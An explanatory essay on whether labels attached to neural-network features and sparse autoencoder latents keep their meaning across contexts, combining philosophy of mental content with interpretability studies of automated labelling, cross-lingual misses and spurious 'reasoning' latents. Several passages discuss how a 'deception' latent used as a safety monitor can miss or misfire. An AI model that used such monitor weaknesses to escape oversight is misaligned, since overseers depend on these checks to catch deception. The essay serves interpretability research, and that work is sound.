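# Whether labels on neural network features can have context-independent meaning

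## What a feature is, how it gets a label, and what "context" can mean

A feature label is a short description, such as "Arabic text" or "deception", that a researcher attaches to something inside a neural network. Labelling is a central activity of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal computation. A developer can monitor the component labelled "deception" while a language model is running, or turn it up or down to change what the model writes. Both uses depend on the label being true wherever the component is active. If the component responds to villains in short stories as well as to lies in customer-service chats, a monitor that relies on it would raise alarms about fiction, and the developer could not predict this from the label.

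Philosophers have long disputed whether a word or thought has meaning by itself or only in relation to something else: the sentence around it, the other words of the language, how people use it, or the world it is about. Each of these has a counterpart in a neural network.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) is the source of a common way to picture this. A *residual stream* runs past all the layers, and each layer reads the stream and adds its own output back to it. In the notation of *Review: A Mathematical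 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on that paper:

$$x_0 = W_E\,t, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1})$$

Here $t$ is the token, and the matrix $W_E$ turns it into the first list of numbers, $x_0$. The functions $h$ are attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. The function $m$ is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into logits. Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so what an early layer writes can stay available to later ones. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that the models write features into small subspaces of the stream and that later layers read them out.

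The numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token are its *activation* there. An activation of $n$ numbers is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and a *direction* is a line in that space along which the network may encode a property. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for single words. Take the list for "king", subtract the list for "man", add the list for "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", so the difference between "woman" and "man" works as a gender direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state the general idea: if features with directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$

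### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons, the individual units of an MLP, are hard to label because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Some do respond to one recognisable property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One neuron in an older vision model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* concludes that one neuron's activation "can mean different things in different contexts".

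The leading explanation is *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

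The price is interference. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ along each neighbouring direction. A reading along one direction therefore depends a little on whatever else is active. The network can afford this as long as few features are active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) puts the regime in one line:

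active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ patterns of active features

It also notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

Neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four contexts, A to D, which never occur together, are equally common and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron is active only in A, the model has to split its prediction among three tokens in the other contexts, and its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is active in both A and B, the prediction is always split between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours the ambiguous neuron. After several attempts to build models without superposition, Bricken and colleagues abandoned that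 approach and decomposed the activations of an ordinary model.

### Sparse autoencoders

Their tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ it computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

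The left-hand equation is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ can be exactly zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned constants. Training minimises, on average over a very large set of activations,

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

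The left term penalises reconstruction errors. The right term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the entries of $\mathbf{f}$, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the autoencoder use fewer of them. Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is one *latent*, and the whole set of latents is the *dictionary*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that many researchers prefer "latent" to "feature" because "feature" has come to cover several different ideas.

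Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 latents. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. The loss is greater in larger models. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. So even a perfect set of labels for the latents would describe an approximation of the network.

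Two details of the equations affect what a label can mean. First, a row of $W_e$ determines when a latent is active, while a column of $W_d$ determines which direction it contributes, and the two can point in different directions. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean identical directions). Second, the autoencoder is trained on activations alone, not on what the model does next, so researchers have to discover any regularity in a latent's effects separately.

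### From activations to a label

A dictionary can hold millions of latents, too many for people to read through. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the labeling of neurons. They collected texts on which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active and had GPT-4 write a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted, from the explanation alone, how active the neuron would be on each token of other texts. An explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons. Most explanations scored poorly, but just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

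In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders and illustrated it with a real latent. They ran the model on a sample of 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. The example latent was active in snippets including "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". In their standard set-up, they give a language model (the explainer) 40 such snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explainer described this latent as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift.

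Another model, the scorer, then received the label and five new snippets. It predicted that the latent would be active on three of them ("We needed to go back to", a phrase about the term "regression", and "game species were driven") and inactive on the other two, one about a baritone and one about students.

In this kind of test, called *detection*, the scorer decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a snippet. In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees snippets with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Across a test set of more than 500 latents, the median label scored about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random labels scored 0.51, close to chance. With a typical label, the scorer therefore misjudges about one snippet in four.

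The two tests, fuzzing and detection, can give different results for the same label. For one latent, the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The label describes the right kind of word but not the kind of passage in which that word activates the latent.

The label also depends on which snippets the explainer is given. When it was given only the strongest activations of another latent, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given examples from the whole range, it added "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a latent about food, the wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

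None of this costs much. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 latents, including $45 for scoring. Some newer methods query the model more directly about the representation. Paulo and colleagues describe one that inserts a latent's direction at a placeholder word in a prompt, then prompts the model to explain what the word means. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also generates its explanations by putting the representation into words.

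### Vehicle and content

So far this report has used "feature" for two different things, as the research literature often does. Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the physical or numerical item that represents something, from its *content*, what the item represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, finds this confusion in well-known papers. Elhage and colleagues write of a neuron that responds to a visual feature such as the colour red, so the feature is something in the image. But they also write that curve detectors "are a feature", which makes the feature part of the network.

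*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two senses of "feature" belong to different research questions. One is which contents a model represents, and the other is which parts of the model are the vehicles that represent them. If "feature" means only the vehicle (a neuron, direction or latent), a label is a hypothesis about its content and can be false. If "feature" also means the content, "the Arabic feature represents Arabic" is true by definition, so no experiment could count against it.

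Whether a label is true then depends on what determines the feature's content. Williams and colleagues list four candidates: the relation of a vehicle (the thing that carries the content) to inputs, outputs, training examples, or other vehicles.

### Four kinds of context

"The label holds in every context" can mean four things, because four kinds of surroundings might make a difference to a feature.

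The most familiar kind of context is the *surrounding text*. The token "die", for example, is an article in German and a verb in English. Networks are sensitive to very fine differences of this kind. In one of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different setting, such as mathematical writing.

Context can also mean the *other features active at the same moment*. The most important property Elhage and colleagues hope to find in networks is decomposability, meaning that researchers can break activations down into features that each mean the same thing however strongly the others are active. This is an explicit claim of context-independence, but only for this kind of context.

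Context can also mean the *rest of the network*, especially the later layers that use the feature. Further training could change those layers without changing the feature's own activations. Under externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on facts outside the network, context also includes the *world and the training history outside the network*, that is, the texts the network learned from and the things those texts were about.

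Experimenters can change the text by writing another prompt, the co-active features by ablating one (removing its contribution) or adding one while keeping the prompt fixed, and the rest of the network by editing its weights. They cannot change the network's history, because it has already happened. A label that remains accurate across a wide range of prompts has therefore been tested only against changes in the text and the combinations of features those prompts happened to produce.

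### Three claims behind one label

A researcher who calls a latent "Arabic text" may be making any of three claims:

- *Same response*: the latent is active on the same property everywhere.
- *Same effect*: it changes what the network does in the same way everywhere.
- *Same content*: it represents the same thing everywhere.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two ways to read a neuron's label. The label can be a claim about response, that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept, or a claim about effect, that the neuron plays a causal part in how the network handles the concept. Detection, fuzzing and correlation scores test only the claim about response. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a good score for an automated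 label shows that the description predicts when a feature is active, but does not confirm the feature's causal role.

Bricken and colleagues tested both the response and the effect of a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent was active. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and the latent's direction raises the logits of Arabic tokens. The response and effect agree, but this model has only one layer, so the latent's direction passes almost directly into the logits and its effect on them is nearly the same every time. In a deeper model, later layers can change this effect, so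 the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same.

Paulo and colleagues found a latent in a deeper model, Gemma 2 9B, that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

An invented feature shows how the same response can go with different effects. It builds on a remark by OpenAI that a neuron active on full stops might signal a coming capital letter or might be counting sentences. Imagine a latent whose strength $s$ is 1 on every full stop that ends a sentence and 0 on every other token. Let $c$ be the strength of another feature, which is 0 at first and becomes 1 once the reply has as many sentences as the user asked for. Two neurons in the next layer read both:

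$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - c), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + c - 1)$$

Neuron $u$ raises the logits of capitalised words, and neuron $v$ raises the logit of the token that ends the reply. At a full stop in the middle of the reply, $s = 1$ and $c = 0$, so $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, and the model begins a new sentence. At the last full stop, $s = 1$ and $c = 1$, so $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, and the model stops. Ablating the latent therefore lowers the logits of capitalised words at a full stop mid-reply, but lowers the logit of the end token at the last one.

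The label "full stop at the end of a sentence" would get a perfect score for response in both situations. As a description of the effect, "next word starts with a capital" would be right in only one. An experimenter could flip the effect without changing the text by setting $c$ by hand. The result also depends on where one measures, because the latent adds the same direction to the activation every time and the difference appears only after the next layer has combined it with $c$.

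The latent might represent the end of a sentence throughout the reply, with the network using this information in two ways, just as a person who hears that it is raining may fetch an umbrella or stay at home. Alternatively, its content might depend on how the network uses it, so that it means something like "capital next" in the middle of the reply and "stop" at the end. Both interpretations are compatible with every value of $s$, $c$, $u$ and $v$, so more measurements of the same kind would not decide between them. Deciding requires an account of what determines a feature's content.

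## Labels based on what activates a feature

On the simplest account, a feature means whatever reliably activates it. If a feature is active only on Arabic script, it means Arabic script. Automated labelling usually works as if this were true, since it starts from the activating snippets alone. The account also seems to favour context-independent labels, because a property that reliably activates a feature should do so whatever the surrounding text.

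### Information and error

Philosophers developed the idea as a theory of thought. On a causal theory of mental content, a brain state is about dogs because dogs cause it. The version closest to interpretability research is Fred Dretske's, which starts from the mathematical theory of communication. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the content of a signal by a conditional probability. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

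$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

Here $s$ is the thing the signal is about, $F$ is a property, and $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes that certain.

Dretske requires certainty because a lower threshold would cause problems. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that something is square (probability 0.91) and the information that it is red (0.91) but not the information that it is both, because the joint probability might be below 0.9. Information would also be lost in copying. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A only about 83% likely ($0.91 \times 0.91$), even though each link meets the threshold. This loss would matter in a transformer, where each layer works on the output of earlier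 layers.

When a real feature is active, its label is not certain to apply. Even the Arabic latent is active on some text that is not Arabic. Dretske's requirement of certainty is somewhat looser than this suggests, because he calculates the probabilities with certain *channel conditions* held fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could break, but as long as it doesn't, the pointer carries information about the voltage. He accepts that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic. For a feature label, the natural choice is the kind of text from which the researcher drew the examples. Researchers would then have to test whether the label still holds on other text.

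Two further points in Dretske's account matter for the experiments below. One is that a coincidental correlation carries no information. If every sphere in a collection happens to be plastic, a detector that depends on the round shape but not on the plastic carries information only about shape. To find out which property the detector depends on, an experimenter needs a sphere made of something else. Collections of text contain many such coincidences.

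The other is that the definition restricts what must be true when the signal occurs, and does not require the signal to occur whenever the property is present. A smoke alarm that works only on weekdays still carries the information that there is smoke each time it sounds. Two quantities keep these apart:

$$\text{precision} = P(\text{property} \mid \text{feature active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{property})$$

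Dretske's condition concerns only precision. A developer who uses a "deception" latent as a monitor also needs sensitivity, because when the latent is inactive, that is supposed to mean there is no deception.

### The disjunction problem

Information in this sense cannot be false, because nothing can carry the information that an animal is a cat if it is not one. But representations can be wrong, as when a person mistakes a fox for a cat. Suppose a feature activates reliably on cats and on small foxes at dusk. On the activation account, it means "cat or small fox at dusk" and is right every time, although the natural description is that it means "cat" and is wrong about the foxes. Any further exception can be added to the label in the same way, so the feature can never be wrong. This is the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*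 traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

Polysemantic features raise the same problem in practice. If a feature's meaning is whatever activates it, the vision neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts has a single meaning, "cat face or car front". Every feature then has exactly one meaning, and a polysemantic feature is one whose shortest accurate label lists things that people consider unrelated. The Arabic latent's activations on non-Arabic text could be errors, noise or part of a wider meaning, and we can't tell which from a record of when the latent is active.

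For the same reason, the account makes context-independent labels too easy to get. A list of every input on which a feature is active, joined by "or", is a label that is true in all of those contexts but useless for predicting whether the feature will be active on a new input. A context-independent label is useful only if it is much shorter than that list and also correct on inputs nobody has examined yet.

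Philosophers have tried several ways to exclude foxes from the meaning of a "cat" feature that also activates on foxes at dusk. One is to count only what activates the feature under *normal conditions*, such as good light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor objects that this doesn't settle what the feature means under other conditions. Even if it means "cat" in good light, it could mean "cat or fox" at dusk. This is contextualism about a single feature, since the meaning changes with the conditions. The feature's reliability in good light doesn't rule it out, so someone who believes in fixed meanings needs a different argument.

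Dretske's own solution relies on learning. A blue patch on a map means water because mapmakers use blue to carry that information, and it still means water where a mapmaker mistakenly puts it on dry land. He proposes that brain structures acquire a similar role when a child learns a concept. The child sees birds and other things, and is corrected, until some structure responds consistently to birds. If the child later calls an aeroplane a bird, that structure falsely represents the aeroplane as a bird.

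Fodor replied that there is no clear moment at which learning stops and mistakes become possible. He also pointed out that if an animal of the confusing kind had turned up during the lessons, it would have activated the structure too, so the pupil may just as well have learned the disjunction. Saying that the teacher meant only birds doesn't help, because the theory was supposed to explain meaning without relying on anyone's intentions. The point about timing is somewhat weaker for a neural network, since a training run ends at a definite step, but the other objection still applies. Nobody corrects a language model for confusing foxes with cats while it learns to predict text, and the training penalises only poor predictions of the next token.

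Fodor's alternative is *asymmetric dependence*. On this view, the feature means "cat" because foxes activate it only because cats do. If cats stopped activating it, foxes would too, but a system that was better at telling them apart could stop responding to foxes and still respond to cats. Critics object that a microelectrode could produce the same brain state with no cats involved. Interpretability researchers do the equivalent when they set a latent's value by hand.

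Another difficulty is that things activate features only through intermediate steps. A dog affects the brain only through a pattern on the retina, so a theory has to explain why the brain state means "dog" rather than "that retinal pattern". This problem is extreme for a language model that reads only text. A latent that is active on mentions of coffee might be responding to the topic, the word, or a token that makes up part of the word. These occur together in ordinary text about coffee, so such text may not show which one the latent responds to.

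### Evidence that some labels hold widely

The Arabic latent comes close to satisfying the activation account. It was easy to test because a program can decide whether a character belongs to the Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues call such a rule a computational proxy, and it lets researchers check a latent against a large body of text without anyone having to judge what each snippet is about. They also found that artificially activating the latent makes the model produce Arabic text. However, script is a visible property of text, and most labels that matter for safety name something more abstract.

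*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) studied a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Its most famous example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses this latent as a model case of a concept inside a network. The latent is active on descriptions that do not name the bridge, on text about it in several languages, and on pictures of it. An image of the bridge and a sentence about it share no tokens and no visible form, so a surface pattern is a poor explanation for the latent's response to both.

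Beckmann and Queloz point out that this alone would not distinguish a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent from a "bridge" or "famous landmark" latent. Templeton and colleagues therefore tested the latent on related inputs. It sometimes activates weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco sights, but reaches its highest values only when the Golden Gate Bridge is present. When they amplified the latent, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, even giving it as the answer when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

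The label therefore fits strong activations better than weak ones, as with the Arabic script feature. Researchers could attach an activation threshold to each label, but a higher threshold lowers sensitivity because it also excludes weak activations that fit the label.

Other researchers can find similar latents in public models. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) picked out a latent labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. It activates on coffee words in an English passage and in its German and Japanese translations. They then wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, from one about quantum fluctuations to one about a creamy cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse. The latent's average and maximum activation both rose from each level to the next.

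Single examples may be unusually good ones, so it helps to have a measurement over many latents at once. The difficulty is to change the form of a text while keeping its meaning fixed. Serbian makes this possible. People write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other without loss. The tokens, however, are completely different. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used 30 sentences to compare the sets of latents that were active in five models of the Gemma family. The measure was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of latents active on both texts by the number active on at least one:

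$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Between the two alphabets, overlap averaged 0.58 for the same sentence and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Changing the alphabet made less difference than rewording the sentence. The overlap for identical sentences also grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

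*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a larger study by the same researcher, used 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic, together with paraphrases that native speakers checked. In Gemma 3 27B, overlap averaged 0.73 when only the alphabet changed, 0.63 when an English sentence was reworded, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic. The hardest comparison was between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, which differ in alphabet, language and wording. Their overlap averaged 0.39 across the layers and reached 0.57 in the lower-middle ones, compared with an average of 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

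Suppose that 15 latents are active on each sentence, which is within the range for the dictionaries Karne used. An overlap of 0.13 then means three or four shared latents, 0.39 means about eight, and 0.57 means about eleven. Many of the active latents therefore depend on a sentence's meaning and stay active when its form changes completely. This is strong evidence against the idea that latents only detect strings of characters. It isn't evidence about the label on any particular latent, because two sets can overlap heavily even when that latent is in only one of them.

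### When the feature stays inactive

Karne then tested the labels, using latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose published label described a topic rather than a form of writing. If such a label were true of every text on that topic, the latent should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. The table gives the share of cases in which the latent was inactive on the Serbian sentence.

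| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin alphabet | Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents were inactive on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. A latent labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin letters, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic. Another, labeled "diseases and conditions", was inactive on a sentence about infectious diseases only when it was in Serbian written in Latin letters.

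The factor of four probably overstates the problem, because Karne selected latents that were active on the English original, which favors a reworded English sentence over a Serbian one. The comparison between the two alphabets avoids this bias, and its gap grows from almost nothing at layer 16 to a factor of 1.35 at layer 53. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent counted as a miss may have been active at an earlier token.

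The pattern matches the likely mix of languages in the training text. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public archive, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Serbian websites also use the Latin alphabet more often than the Cyrillic. Karne concludes that a label is best understood as a claim about the inputs most common in the model's training text. In Dretske's terms, common languages are part of the channel conditions. The label "Olympic athletes" leaves out these conditions, so a reader cannot tell from it that the latent is less reliable in Serbian.

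Latents can also fail to activate on relevant examples within one language. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, designed a test for this that needs no label. For each latent, they collected 15 snippets that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind. For a latent that is active on "watermelon", these might include a sorbet recipe and a report of a watermelon-eating contest. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

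One study sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of a million for the model Gemma 2 2B, and tested those it could on new texts meant to imitate real snippets that activate the latent. Most did well. But of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, human judges compared them with the real snippets without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real snippets, compared with 83% of the real snippets themselves.

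The failure rate of about 6% is modest, but it applies to a favourable selection of latents. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stopped activating when their examples were cut to the ten tokens on either side of the active one, which left 2,061 of the 10,000. Some of the excluded latents must depend on text more than ten tokens away.

Neither study shows that a latent's meaning changes. On Dretske's definition, a latent that is active on English text about athletes but inactive on Serbian text about them could carry the same information every time it is active. But the latent can be inactive when the topic is present, which is a problem for monitors because they depend on inferring from an inactive latent that the topic is absent.

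### When the feature is active on something else

False alarms threaten the content of a label because they lower its precision. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found early evidence of this problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and looked for what those sentences had in common. Sentences from one dataset would suggest a single, simple concept, but sentences from another would suggest a different one just as convincingly. The same thing happened with directions that combined many neurons. This was partly because each dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, so a complicated response can look simple within it.

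Researchers still label the features of sparse autoencoders, which were meant to be cleaner than neurons, from a limited set of examples. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to coffee" near the end of Llama 3.1 8B that is active on the token "coff", and therefore on "coffin". When they turned it down, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with a word like "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature with a label about Morocco is active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", is just as active on text about a photographer adjusting a camera's exposure.

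Three of their other latents show how much sensitivity to context can vary under similar labels:

- The latent for "mentions of coffee and related terms" is active on coffee words with or without a sentence around them.
- A latent for "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" is active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa".
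- A latent for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is inactive on the word "coffee" by itself. It is active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison".

In the "Africa" example, the latent's response to the word "Africa" depends on context, but the meaning of its label need not, because "a word in a passage about coffee" is a fair description of both phrases. A latent can use the surrounding text to detect the same thing every time. Any latent for a topic has to do this, since the same words occur in passages on many topics.

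Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked these cases, which show what can go wrong but not how often. In a more systematic comparison, they took five coffee-related latents from the same layer and chose ten terms to fit each latent's label. The latents did not respond most strongly to the terms chosen for them, so the differences between the five labels were little help in predicting how the latents differed.

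A mistaken label matters more for reasoning, which safety researchers would very much like to detect, than for coffee. Several groups had looked for "reasoning" features by comparing a latent's activations on worked-out solutions with its activations on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, since worked solutions are full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let". Because reasoning and these words tend to occur together, the comparison can't show which of them activates the latent.

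To separate the two, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens on which each latent was most active into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became measurably more active, though some increases were small. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, between 23% and 66% of the latents showed a large increase.

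A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then had up to ten rounds to look for counterexamples for 248 of the latents that had passed this test. It proposed what each latent might be detecting, wrote passages without reasoning to activate it, and reworded real reasoning to stop it from activating. None of the 248 latents met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of "We are given".

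This standard is demanding, because ten rounds of deliberate search could probably turn up a counterexample to many labels that work well on ordinary text. The results also apply only to single latents chosen by this method. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning might be spread over many latents, or that a latent might mix real reasoning with the words that signal it.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect the problem. Suppose the activation on a piece of reasoning is

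$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and the next, spread randomly over $k-1$ other directions. Suppose also that the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, all perpendicular. Minimising the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty $\lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$ then has a simple solution. Every coordinate moves towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any coordinate smaller than that becomes exactly zero.

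Let $a = b = 1$, so the cue and the varying part are equally strong overall, and let $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.8. If the varying part has 100 directions, its coordinates are typically about 0.1 in size, and about 95 of them fall below the cut-off of 0.2. The code keeps 64% of the cue's energy (its squared length) and about 1% of the varying part's. Ma and colleagues prove that the share kept from the varying part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. This model is simplified, since real autoencoders learn their directions during training, but it explains why a sparse dictionary might contain a latent for "wait" and none for reasoning.

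*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) raises a different difficulty in a study of *answerability*, whether a question can be answered from the information available. The researchers used 2,000 questions about short passages to search dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2, looking for latents that separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The best latents classified new questions of the same type with an accuracy of about 0.8. The researchers then tested these latents on other kinds of question. In one dataset, the model is given the values of two variables and must complete an equation that may contain a third, unknown one. In another, it must state the age of a person who may be famous or unknown.

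Several of the latents selected on passages did well on the equations and a few did well on the celebrities, but they did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The researchers found good latents for each of these three tests earlier in the network, but the search on passages had not selected them. Someone who had seen only the passages could reasonably have labeled a latent "unanswerable question" when it responds to only one kind of unanswerable question.

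### Could better labels or better features solve the problem?

A defender of context-independent meaning can accept all of these results. They can argue that a label is a hypothesis, and that a wrong label does not show that the feature's meaning varies. If a feature labeled "references to coffee" also activates on "coffin", the researcher should change the label to "the token 'coff'", which is accurate in both contexts. If a latent responds to a mixture of things, the autoencoder has failed to separate them, and a better one would. Beckmann and Queloz take roughly this view of the flaws in current dictionaries, and note that researchers are already proposing remedies.

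Labelling a feature by what activates it works well for the BERT neurons and most of the coffee latents. Examples from several datasets would have shown that the neurons' labels were misleading. "Forms of the word 'exposure'" covers both hazards and cameras, and "something that a person drinks" covers both the coffee and the poison. The approach also works for many of the supposed reasoning latents, for which the language model suggested more modest labels. In these cases the meaning never varied, and the original label was too ambitious. But a developer who wanted to monitor reasoning now has an accurate label for a phrase like "Let's break down" and still has nothing that detects reasoning.

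This repair is harder to apply to the Serbian results. Karne suggests collecting examples in several languages before writing a label, or adding a warning when a latent responds differently to equivalent texts. Either would help users, but an accurate label for the latent in the skier example would have to be something like "Olympic athletes, in English and Russian, and less reliably in Serbian, especially in Cyrillic". Like "cat in good light, cat or fox at dusk", this label is true in every context only because it lists the contexts, and the simple label still holds only in some of them. Changing the labeller didn't help either, as labels from two language models led to almost the same gap between the alphabets at every layer.

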